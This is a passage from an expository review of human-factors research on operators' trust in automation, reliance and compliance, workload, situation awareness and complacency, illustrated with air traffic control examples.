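Yang and colleagues measured these changes trial by trial. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then gave them 40 pairs, each containing one picture they had seen. Participants chose a picture, received advice from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

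| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice moved trust roughly three times as much as good advice. This imbalance, which researchers often call a negativity bias, need not be a mistake. Under Gao and Lee's rule, with the simple scoring used above, trust in an aid that is right 80% of the time stays around 80. Each failure then lowers trust four times as much as each success raises it, and the two balance over the long run. Someone who only tracked how often the aid was right would therefore show at least as large an imbalance as these participants. However, if this explains the imbalance, it should have been greater in the groups with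 more reliable aids. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes, but with 75 people in three groups they could have missed one.

Trust also depended on the result of the task. Among people whose first answer was right, trust in the aid fell 5.0 points after bad advice if the final answer was wrong and 3.7 points if it was right. Yang and colleagues interpret this as outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. However, people who started with the right answer could end with the wrong one only by following the bad advice, so the larger drop may reflect having been misled. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the bad result.

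Good advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the person's own first answer had been wrong, and by 1.2 points when it had been right. This is reasonable if people value advice for what it adds. The controller will therefore be slow to trust software that mostly confirms what they have already seen, however accurate it is.

### Forty drivers in a simulator

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tracked both trust and behaviour in 40 drivers with little or no experience of automated driving. In a simulator, the car drove itself on a motorway. Drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet, but they remained responsible for safety and could take over at any time. Each person drove the same 33-kilometre stretch three times, taking about 15 minutes each time. Eight times per drive, the experimenters asked over an intercom how much the driver trusted the system at that moment,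 from 1 to 7. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the driver was looking.

The low-risk drive came first, in sunshine with a reliable car. The high-risk drive took place in heavy rain with poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly toward the lane marking four times. The experimenters also told drivers that half their payment depended on how well this drive went, though everyone was later paid in full.

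| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1–7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the tablet | 42% | 27% |

Drivers trusted the car less under high risk and acted accordingly, but it is less certain that risk was the reason. The car swerved during the high-risk drive, so drivers may have been responding to its worse performance as much as to the rain or the money. Everyone also did the high-risk drive second. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order should have worked against their result, because trust usually grows with use, but a swerve may also look worse straight after a flawless drive.

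In the third drive, the automation failed and the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. This happened early in the drive for half the participants and late for the other half. The researchers traced the recovery of trust in the early group, because enough of the drive remained to observe it. Trust dropped after the first swerve. It was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it recovered fully over several ratings.

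Monitoring seemed to return to normal faster than trust did. Drivers looked at the road more when the car failed, but then went back to their videos without the gradual return that Ebinger and colleagues had expected. The researchers can't say whether behaviour recovers faster than trust or whether their measure missed a slower adjustment. If it does recover faster, drivers may be watching the tablet again while they still doubt the car.

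The timing of the failure made no clear difference. Trust fell by 31% of its previous level after an early failure and by 35% after a late one. Ebinger and colleagues had expected the late failure to do less damage because drivers would understand the system better by then. Gao and Lee's rule gives an equal percentage drop if a failure sets *B* to 0, whereas a running count would give a smaller drop later on. The comparison is weak evidence for either, partly because both groups had already driven for half an hour with automation, although the experimenters told them that each drive used a different version. Each group also had 20 drivers, with wide variation between them, so the data are compatible with a true difference of ten percentage points in either direction.

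Trust recovered fully in these drivers, but not in the operators of Lee and Moray's plant. This may be because an operator who has switched a pump to manual learns nothing more about its automatic controller, whereas the drivers saw the car keep its lane for the rest of the trip. It may also have helped that the failures were short and, in a simulator, hurt nobody.

### Emotion

In a doctoral dissertation, *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, Shirase (2026) tested whether happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear affect trust in an automated aid for screening x-ray images. The study succeeded in inducing some of these emotions, but emotion had no significant relationship with trust in the aid or reliance on it. A person's general propensity to trust strongly predicted their initial trust.

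This counts against the idea that an operator's anger or cheerfulness alone changes their trust in a machine. It is less of a problem for Lee and See, whose argument concerns feelings that arise when automation meets or violates the operator's expectations. Unlike a bad mood after an argument at home, a controller's feeling alarmed at a missed conflict carries information about the software.

### Is calibration the right goal?

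Lee and See wanted designers to aim for appropriate trust, because an operator who trusts automation too much may miss its errors, and one who trusts it too little gives up useful help. They use "calibration" to mean the match between trust and the automation's actual capability. They add that trust should distinguish good automation from slightly worse automation, and be specific to the function and the moment. For example, a controller might trust the software with cruising aircraft but not with climbing ones, and trust it less during a storm.

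Chiou and Lee (2023), in *Trusting Automation*, argue that this goal is too narrow. The criticism carries some weight because John Lee helped make calibration central to the field. In their view, researchers who study calibration treat the automation as fixed and examine how people should adjust to it. But they argue that more capable automation can also adjust to people, so designers should support a continuing process of trusting, in which the automation responds to the person and the two can resolve conflicting goals. Chiou and Lee analyse this process through the situation, the signs each side uses to interpret the other, the sequence of their exchanges and their strategies.

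Conflict software might propose turning an aircraft that is carrying a patient to hospital. A controller with well-calibrated trust would know how likely the turn is to be safe, but would still want the other aircraft to turn instead, for reasons other than safety. Software that could accept this preference and offer a new solution would improve their cooperation more than an accurate reliability figure would.

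Calibration is also hard to measure. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people whose aid was right 70% of the time finished with an average trust of 57 out of 100. This doesn't show that they trusted the aid too little, because the scale ran from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", and a rating of 70 doesn't necessarily correspond to 70% accuracy. Researchers can more safely say that trust moved in the right direction, as it did across the three groups, which finished at 57, 74 and 82.

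Still, calibration is worth keeping as a goal. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) points out that drivers use trust to decide when to let the car drive. Drivers who trust it too little lose the benefits of automation, and those who trust it too much endanger themselves and others. The relational view is also less developed so far. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, who include Chiou, describe it as still conceptual and note that few empirical papers have tried to build models on it.

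Operators still need to calibrate their trust in responsive automation, because they must judge how far to trust its responses. Software can't give a controller information about a conflict it has missed, so the controller must still doubt it enough to check the traffic. Even a well-judged overall level of trust is of limited help. A controller who knows that the software misses one conflict in a hundred knows to keep looking, but knows where to look only with more specific knowledge of when the software fails.

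## What determines how much an operator depends on automation?

An air traffic controller complies with conflict-detection software by acting on its alerts, and relies on it by leaving aircraft alone when there is no alert. A controller who knows how the software tends to fail can depend on it in one of these ways but not the other. A false alarm is evidence about how far to trust the alerts, and a miss is evidence about how far to trust the absence of one.

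Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 pairs of aircraft are in conflict. As in the earlier example, the software catches 95% of conflicts and gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless pairs until designers lower the alert threshold, which raises these figures to 99% and 17%. The table shows how many pairs fall into each group before and after the change.

| | Conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 before, 99 after | 495 before, 1,683 after |
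| Silence | 5 before, 1 after | 9,405 before, 8,217 after |

Before the change, 16% of the 590 alerts are real, and five of the 9,410 cases with no alert involve a conflict. Afterwards, fewer than 6% of the 1,782 alerts are real, but only one of the 8,218 cases with no alert involves a conflict.

A controller who tracked these figures would now trust alerts less and the absence of an alert more. By this logic, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

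### Can false alarms reduce reliance too?

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley trace this logic to work by Meyer and test it on 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials.

One group had no aid, another had an aid that was always right, and the other two had aids that were right 60% of the time. One of these aids gave 32 false alarms and never missed a failure, and the other missed 32 of the 40 failures and never gave a false alarm. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

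| | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct alert | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with a false alarm | – | 35% | – |
| Agreed with a correct silence | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with a miss | – | – | 5% |
| Time to respond to a correct alert | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

As predicted, students whose aid missed failures agreed less with it when it was silent, but responded to its alerts as fast as students with a perfect aid. Also as predicted, false alarms reduced compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a correct alert.

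But false alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. Before any alert sounded, students whose aid gave false alarms had an average tracking error of 243, compared with less than 135 for students with a perfect aid or no aid. They also tracked worse than the perfect-aid group on trials where the aid stayed silent throughout. When their aid was silent, the gauge was always safe, so they could have ignored it and concentrated on the joystick. Overall, they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid.

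The table's agreement rates suggest less damage to reliance. When the aid was correctly silent, the students agreed with it 92% of the time, almost the same rate as those with a perfect aid. The measures can differ because someone may agree with a silence only after checking the gauge, and checking harms the tracking.

Looking at the gauge early may not show a loss of reliance, either. These students heard an alert on 72 of the 80 trials, so they may have been preparing for an alert that was very likely to come. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but pointed out that preparation should have made responses faster, and the responses were slower. The frequent alerts may instead have distracted the students, or false alarms may be so noticeable that they lower trust in the whole aid.

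Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, examined whether an error's noticeability affects trust. In their study, 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss dangers or to give false alarms. The researchers made the two kinds of error equally noticeable, and both lowered trust by similar amounts. Misses are often easier to overlook than false alarms, which may explain why Johnson found that false alarms lowered trust more.

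Even so, participants complied more with the aid that tended to miss dangers and relied more on the one that tended to give false alarms. A trust rating therefore couldn't show whether an aid's errors would reduce compliance or reliance. False alarms may also have reduced reliance, but by less than misses did.

*Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* is the dissertation behind a study by Sanchez and colleagues of 60 younger and 60 older adults. It used a simulated agricultural vehicle, in which participants did a tracking task by hand while an imperfect system helped them avoid collisions. The two kinds of error again produced distinct patterns of dependence, which differed depending on whether the system sounded an alarm or stayed silent. The more recent the errors, the less people trusted the system and the less reliable they thought it was.

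The results suggested that older adults can adjust their behaviour to such a system. Their trust may be less responsive. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* found that younger adults lowered their trust after automation failures more than older adults did. The tasks were too different to combine the findings with confidence, but the findings are a reason not to judge older operators' behaviour from their trust ratings.

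### Trust compared with self-confidence

When operators can switch automation off, they have to decide whether they would do better without it. Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that operators use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task by hand.

Suppose a controller rates trust in the software at 7 and self-confidence at 8, on a scale from 1 to 10. By this rule, the controller works by hand. If the controller then moves to an unfamiliar sector and self-confidence drops to 5, the controller switches the software on, even though trust is still 7. A colleague with trust at 5 and self-confidence at 3 would use the software from the start.

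Operators decide whether to use automation based on beliefs that can be wrong. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports that in a 1995 study by Riley, self-confidence influenced the use of automation but did not accurately reflect competence. In 2003, de Vries and colleagues found that people who planned routes badly by hand were no more likely to use an automated planner than people who planned them well.

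Many of the early experiments on this choice were small or changed several things at once. Patton ran three new ones.

#### Dispatching trucks

In the first experiment, about 150 students dispatched trucks within three seconds of their filling up, while matching package barcodes. An aid could signal when a truck was full, and it was right on 13 of every 15 trucks. The barcodes were easy to tell apart in one condition and hard in the other. After trying each condition with and without the aid, students chose whether to use it for another block of trials.

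The harder barcodes made students worse at both tasks. For example, they dispatched 57% of trucks on time instead of 63%. But the share who chose the aid did not differ significantly between the conditions (60% and 55%), and neither did students' confidence in dispatching trucks by hand. This is what we would expect if self-confidence drives the choice. However, workload ratings rose only from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5, so a larger increase might still have affected the choice.

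Students who never chose the aid trusted it less than the others did, but those who chose it twice did not trust it more than those who chose it once. Self-confidence was highest among students who never chose the aid, lower among those who chose it once, and lowest among those who chose it twice. These differences don't establish that the beliefs came before the choices, because students rated their trust and self-confidence after making each choice and working through the block that followed.

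Students who had first done the task by hand were also more likely to choose the aid than those who had started with it. Patton had expected the opposite, because people prefer what they know. The gap between self-confidence and trust was almost the same in the two groups, so it can't explain the difference. Patton suggests that starting by hand made the aid's benefit easier to notice.

#### Finding the hostile ship

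The second experiment varied the difficulty of the task the aid helped with. Fifty people recruited online steered a ship on a screen among 5, 10, 15 or 20 others, one of which was following or copying their movements. They had to identify that ship and say what it was doing. The aid highlighted suspicious ships. Participants were right 26% of the time without the aid and 43% with it.

Difficulty had a weak effect on how often participants chose the aid. The rate did not differ significantly across all four levels, but it did in a follow-up comparison of the extremes. Participants chose the aid on 52% of trials with 5 ships and 63% of trials with 20. The aid was less accurate with more ships. It had highlighted the hostile ship by the end of 89% of trials with 5 ships and 62% of trials with 20. If anything, participants used the aid more when it was less reliable, perhaps because they felt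 less able to do without it.

Participants' performance without the aid was unrelated to how often they chose it (*r* = .007, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship). The people who most needed help were therefore no more likely to ask for it, even though the program told them after every trial whether they had been right.

The third experiment, with 86 people in the analysis, used 2, 15 or 28 ships. Patton tried to change how difficult 15 ships seemed by showing some people 2 ships first and others 28, but both groups found 15 ships about equally difficult. The results still show how trust, self-confidence and use of the aid changed with the number of ships.

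| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials on which people chose the aid | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| Perceived difficulty (1–5) | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Average trust rating | 3.2 | 3.2–3.3 | 3.5 |
| Average self-confidence rating | 3.3 | 2.3–2.4 | 2.2 |

The ranges cover the two groups that saw 15 ships. As the number of ships rose from 2 to 15, trust hardly changed, but self-confidence fell by almost a point and use of the aid rose by 33 percentage points. These averages fit Lee and Moray's rule well. People chose the aid about half the time with 2 ships, when trust and self-confidence were about equal, and on most trials with 15 ships, when trust was clearly higher than self-confidence.

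The rule predicted individual choices less well. Trust minus self-confidence had a correlation of .32 with use of the aid and accounted for about 10% of the variation. The correlation was nearly as strong for self-confidence alone (−.28) but much weaker for trust alone (.12). When a statistical model included the number of ships, self-confidence still predicted use but trust did not. Patton also asked people directly whether they or the aid were better at the task. Their answers had a correlation of .24 with use, slightly weaker than that of the difference between the two ratings.

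Large differences in the difficulty of the aided task thus affected whether people chose to use the aid, but making a concurrent task harder had no detectable effect. In the control centre, if a controller's phone calls become more demanding but their confidence in separating aircraft stays high, they may leave the conflict software off when it could help them most.

### How closely do trust and dependence go together?

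Patton also reviewed studies that recorded both trust ratings and actual dependence, such as how often people used an aid or agreed with it. The mean weighted correlation between the two was .15. Individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, with a standard deviation of .27.

A correlation of .15 means trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in dependence. If both measures followed bell curves and we picked two controllers at random, the one with more trust would also depend more on the software about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if trust and dependence were unrelated.

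The review treats monitoring separately because looking at automation, or at the data behind it, differs from acting on its advice. The average correlation between trust and monitoring was −.14, so people with more trust monitored slightly less. This average includes a study in which people could reveal extra information before deciding whether to accept advice, and people with more trust did so more often. Without that study, the average is −.31, so trust accounts for about 10% of the variation in monitoring. Patton argues that this study doesn't belong with the others because a glance takes much less effort than finding and interpreting new information.

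That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves only three correlations, one of which comes from the six students in Muir and Moray's pasteurisation plant. Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people looked at an automated task less often when they trusted its performance more. Trust based on how the automation worked or what it was for showed no such relationship.

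#### How solid is the average?

The average for dependence rests on 25 correlations from about ten papers. One paper, by Chien and colleagues, supplies five of them and seems to count the same 360 people three times, which makes up half of the review's combined sample. Weighting the 25 correlations by sample size gives an average of about .16, which falls to .10 without that paper. Patton's own figure later appears in the dissertation as .13 and .11. All of these values are small, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which one is right.

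The highest and lowest correlations between trust and use are less informative because they come from samples too small for a precise estimate. The highest, .71, comes from Muir and Moray's six students and is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.24 to .97. The three lowest, from −.17 to −.23, come from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with 18 people.

Averaging may also hide a difference between reliance and other forms of dependence. All nine correlations that Patton lists under reliance are positive, while those for compliance and for switching automation on are positive in some studies and negative in others. But one of the papers reported a significant correlation with reliance and gave no figure for compliance, where it found no significant relationship. Such selective reporting could exaggerate the difference between reliance and compliance.

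Two features of the studies could make the correlation small even if trust strongly affects behaviour. First, people often use rating scales differently, which adds noise and weakens the correlation. Second, participants in a study usually work with the same automation, which removes much of the variation in trust that comes from some machines being better than others.

The correlations also compare different people, so they don't show whether someone depends more on automation when their own trust rises. Suppose one controller usually rates their trust in the software at 8 and uses it 40% of the time, while another rates theirs at 5 and uses it 60% of the time. Comparing the two would suggest that trust reduces use, even if each controller uses the software 10 percentage points more whenever their own rating rises by one.

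*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a version of the review, reaches the same conclusion about the average. It also compares experiments that changed the automation's reliability, in which better reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as dependence. The exact ratio depends on how we put ratings and rates of use on a common scale, but both trust and dependence tend to rise when automation improves. An experimenter who sees only this shared rise could easily mistake one for a measure of the other.

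### Reliability, workload and freedom to choose

Operators generally depend more on better automation, but seldom in proportion to its reliability, which they often underestimate. Even depending on it in exact proportion would not be ideal. Suppose an aid that chooses between two answers is right 80% of the time, and an operator with no better information agrees with it at random 80% of the time. The operator is right when they agree with good advice (64% of the time) or reject bad advice (4%), for a total of 68%. If they always agreed, they would be right 80% of the time. Disagreeing improves accuracy only if the operator knows something that helps them identify the bad advice.

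When people can switch automation on and off, its reliability sometimes has little effect on how much they use it. In a study by Ranes and colleagues, 17 aviators used automation for similar amounts of time whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. The researchers suggest that both levels seemed good enough to someone handling four subtasks at once. But the trials lasted only about five minutes, which may have been too short for the aviators to learn the difference, and a study with so few people could have missed a moderate effect.

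The aviators had reason to use the automation, since their task scores were about one point higher for each additional 10% of the time it was on. But they did not rate their workload any lower when they used it more, perhaps because they kept supervising it. This could weaken the link between trust and use, because an operator who trusts the automation but still feels obliged to watch it saves little effort by switching it on.

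Workload can change dependence without changing trust because a busier operator has less time for each task. A controller who can check every recommendation when handling five aircraft may have to accept most of them unchecked when handling twenty, without believing that the software has improved. Consistent with this, the aviators' workload ratings averaged about 21 when they accepted a prompt to switch the automation on and about 16 when they didn't, while their trust ratings did not predict whether they would accept.

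Only three of the studies in Patton's review provide usable evidence on what a change in workload does to both trust and dependence or monitoring, and they disagree:

- Zhang and Yang found that more work changed neither trust nor reliance, although people looked at the automated task for less time.
- Karpinsky and colleagues found that people looked at the automated task less and also trusted the automation less.
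- Chien and colleagues found more trust and more compliance under a heavier load, but less reliance.

The second result reverses the usual relationship, in which people who trust automation less watch it more. The heavier load may have left operators too little time to watch automation they had begun to doubt.

Patton cites Hoff and Bashir's proposal that trust and dependence are less closely related when operators have less freedom to decide or can't tell how much the automation is helping them. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, similarly propose that trust mediates the effect of other factors on dependence only if the operator faces a salient choice and depending on the automation involves risk. Many laboratory tasks involve little risk, which is another reason to be careful about applying their correlations to a control room.

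Switching between levels of automation takes effort, even when operators are free to choose. Patton describes research in which people who could choose among several levels tended to pick one and stay with it. Their trust might rise or fall over an hour, but not enough to make switching again worth the effort. Who starts the automation may also matter. The aviators' total use was more strongly related to switching it on unprompted than to accepting a prompt. Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that operators use automation for longer when they decide to start it themselves, but people may also start it unprompted on the subtasks where they expect to need it longest.

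At the other extreme, if an employer requires controllers to use the conflict software, a controller who distrusts it will depend on it as much as a colleague who trusts it. Patton suggests that the distrustful controller will find the work more stressful and may watch the software more, at the expense of other tasks. These effects would not appear in the centre's log of accepted recommendations.

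## How does automating a task change workload, situation awareness and monitoring?

Software that resolves most conflicts leaves the controller to watch the software and take over when it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants but includes some examples from flight decks, argues that automation makes both jobs harder. Designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, but they leave the operator every task they can't work out how to automate. These tasks are often rare and difficult, and the operator no longer gets the practice that routine manual work provided.

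### What the operator loses

One effect of automating a task is that operators lose manual skill, which fades without use. Experienced plant operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly, whereas inexperienced operators overshoot and the output swings around the target. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may control the plant like a novice. If the output then swings, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged the adjustment.

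Operators' knowledge of the process also fades, because people remember best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of the time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

Operators also lose their picture of what the process is doing now, which researchers later called situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build this picture. It consists more of the operator's predictions and past decisions than of raw readings. A controller who separates aircraft by hand must predict where each one will be in five minutes. If software gives the instructions, the controller no longer does that work, so they know less about the traffic and need longer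 to respond when the software fails. When two aircraft are closing at 16 miles a minute, the controller does not have 15 minutes to rebuild the picture.

An operator's understanding of the situation can go out of date in minutes, while skill and knowledge fade over much longer periods. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can test for the loss of situation awareness, but it provides little evidence about the loss of skill and knowledge.

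Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can detect abnormal readings instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a device that keeps a tank full by opening the inlet wider will hide a slow leak until the inlet is fully open.

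When a computer uses more information than a person can and processes it faster, even an attentive operator may be unable to check its decisions. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, although the plant may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

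### Does automation reduce workload?

Automation removes some work but adds the work of supervising it. Bainbridge described a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's decisions too. In another study, people controlled a single process better by hand, but an autopilot improved control in a cockpit simulator, where they had much more to do.

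Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 young adults three tasks at once: keeping a target centred with a joystick, watching four gauges for abnormal readings, and keeping two fuel tanks at a set level. Three groups of six had one task automated for ten minutes, then resumed doing it manually. Joystick control and gauge monitoring each improved when another task was automated, though the benefit shrank with practice.

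After the ten minutes, participants did the automated task by hand about as well as before. Groups of six are too small to rule out a modest loss, but we would expect this result if skills take much longer than ten minutes to fade. Participants were also asked to supervise the automation by noting its occasional small errors, but they reported only 50% of them in the joystick task, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management.

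Findings on workload in partially automated cars are also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found about the same workload as in manual driving, while others found that automation moved workload away from the ideal level.

A lower workload isn't always better, either. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the work demands less of it. If so, a controller who has had a quiet morning may have less attention available for a sudden failure than a colleague who has been moderately busy. The more common assumption is that capacity stays fixed and automation frees some of it for other tasks.

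### Pooling eighteen experiments

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a proposed trade-off in which a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens and colleagues attribute the worse performance to a loss of situation awareness.

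The main evidence is a meta-analysis that Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published in 2014. It pooled 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The original papers rarely reported the size of their effects, so the researchers used rank orders. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, and treated results as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's *τ*. Without ties, this is:

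*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

*C* is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated condition has the higher score, and *D* is the number in which it has the lower score. An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs. If two of them count towards *C* and one towards *D*, *τ* is 1/3. The table shows the average *τ* across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average *τ* | *p* (one-tailed) |
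|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while automation works | 16 | +.51 | < .001 |
| Main task by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −.34 | .03 |
| Secondary task while automation works | 8 | +.29 | .04 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −.24 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |

More automation was clearly associated with better routine performance. The other results are less certain. The tests were one-tailed, meaning they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. In two-tailed tests, neither the breakdown result nor the situation awareness result would have been significant at the usual 5% level.

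The results behind these averages also varied. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, showed no relationship in four and rose in two. Workload ratings fell in six, did not change in four and rose in two.

#### From analysing to choosing

The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also helps choose what to do. The average *τ* for performance after a breakdown was −.90. In the control centre, the first kind would highlight two converging aircraft, and the second would also recommend a turn. The researchers suggest that people stay more aware of a situation when they choose the actions themselves, much as they remember words they have produced better than words they have read.

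This idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Judging by the individual results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, and one was the supervisory control study with three aids mentioned earlier. Two similar experiments from one research group can't establish a boundary that holds for aircraft, power stations and hospitals.

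The researchers also questioned the common advice to choose a medium degree of automation. They found no level below which adding automation brought only benefits. Where people's ability to take over manually is a serious concern, they recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

The meta-analysis tests only part of Bainbridge's argument. Most participants were students who learned the task for the experiment, so they had no long-practised skill to lose. Some of the evidence for lost awareness was also indirect, because the researchers counted missing the automation's errors or following its bad advice as a loss of awareness. Using lost awareness to explain those same mistakes could therefore be circular.

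### Does the trade-off hold for experts?

Only three of the 18 experiments used experts. One of these, Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic control, found no significant relationship between the degree of automation and any measure in the table.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. During the test, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation did not handle the failure significantly worse, and they scored better on the study's measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine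 systems".

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test because the automation never failed. This is the most serious objection for anyone interested in automation errors. The faulty valve was part of the plant, and the software that guided the operators through the procedures kept working. The control centre's equivalent would be an aircraft losing its radio while the conflict software works normally, and we would expect that software to help a controller handle the problem.

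The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether better routine performance came with worse performance in a failure. Its measure of situation awareness is questionable too. Operators had to say how important various plant readings were at that moment, but not what the readings were, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

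A weaker objection, from Wickens and colleagues, is that the study had only eight crews in each counterbalanced condition, so it could have missed a real decline in performance. But a small sample can't readily explain why measured awareness improved, and the meta-analysis has a similar problem because it treated non-significant differences as ties. Bayesian statistics would help because they can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence either way.

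Wickens and colleagues also thought the study gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings. These ratings supported the lumberjack effect, because operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems when they had more automation. But these problems are well known, so the operators may have been reporting what they expected as well as what they experienced.

More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, as they had already argued in an exchange with Kaber. They say complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways, so they would rather study complex settings directly and draw design principles from those studies. This is a good reason to run more experiments with real crews. But if complex systems are that unpredictable, a result from one nuclear simulator is also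 an uncertain guide to other plants, and even more so to different settings such as control towers.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an automation failure, which Skraaning and Jamieson's later taxonomy may help clarify. For now, the lumberjack effect has reasonable support from studies of novices doing fairly simple tasks, but Wickens and colleagues themselves call its application to real work an open question.

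### The complacency experiments

Situation awareness concerns what operators know, and research on complacency concerns the narrower question of how well they check the automation. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people. Both used the same kind of flight simulation as the 1992 study, with a joystick task, a fuel task and gauges to monitor. This time, software monitored the gauges throughout, and participants did the other two tasks by hand.

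The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 people. Sixteen gauge malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block, and the software corrected most of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the abnormal reading and press a key before the gauge reset itself ten seconds after the malfunction began.

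For half the participants, the software caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every block, 14 for some people and nine for others. For the other half, the number alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. Both halves therefore had to find an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block that the software missed, and differed only in whether its reliability changed.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but people whose software varied in reliability detected more of its failures in every later block. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for the constant-reliability group stayed low. Within the constant-reliability group, detection did not differ significantly between people whose software caught 14 malfunctions and people whose software caught nine, although these subgroups were small.

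Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the difference from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that when a device behaves the same way each time, people form an early view of it and stop reconsidering. If so, a controller should be most at risk with software whose performance never seems to change, even if that performance is only moderately good.

For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the software off, so participants had to find every malfunction themselves. Those who had worked with constant reliability improved but still did worse than the others, so some of the effect persisted without the automation.

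The 1993 experiments also included people who only monitored the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. We might expect the opposite from Bainbridge's point about vigilance, since people with nothing else to do should get bored first. But the 24 people in the first experiment had failures to find in every ten-minute block, and if the gauges-only participants did too, they had much more to keep them alert than someone whose plant fails twice a year. Boredom may still be the main problem when failures are very rare, and competition between tasks may be the main problem when they are more common.

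### Attention as the common cause

The comparison between one task and several is central to Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation of complacency. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, they connect complacency with automation bias, the tendency to accept a decision aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Automation bias can lead to errors of omission and commission.

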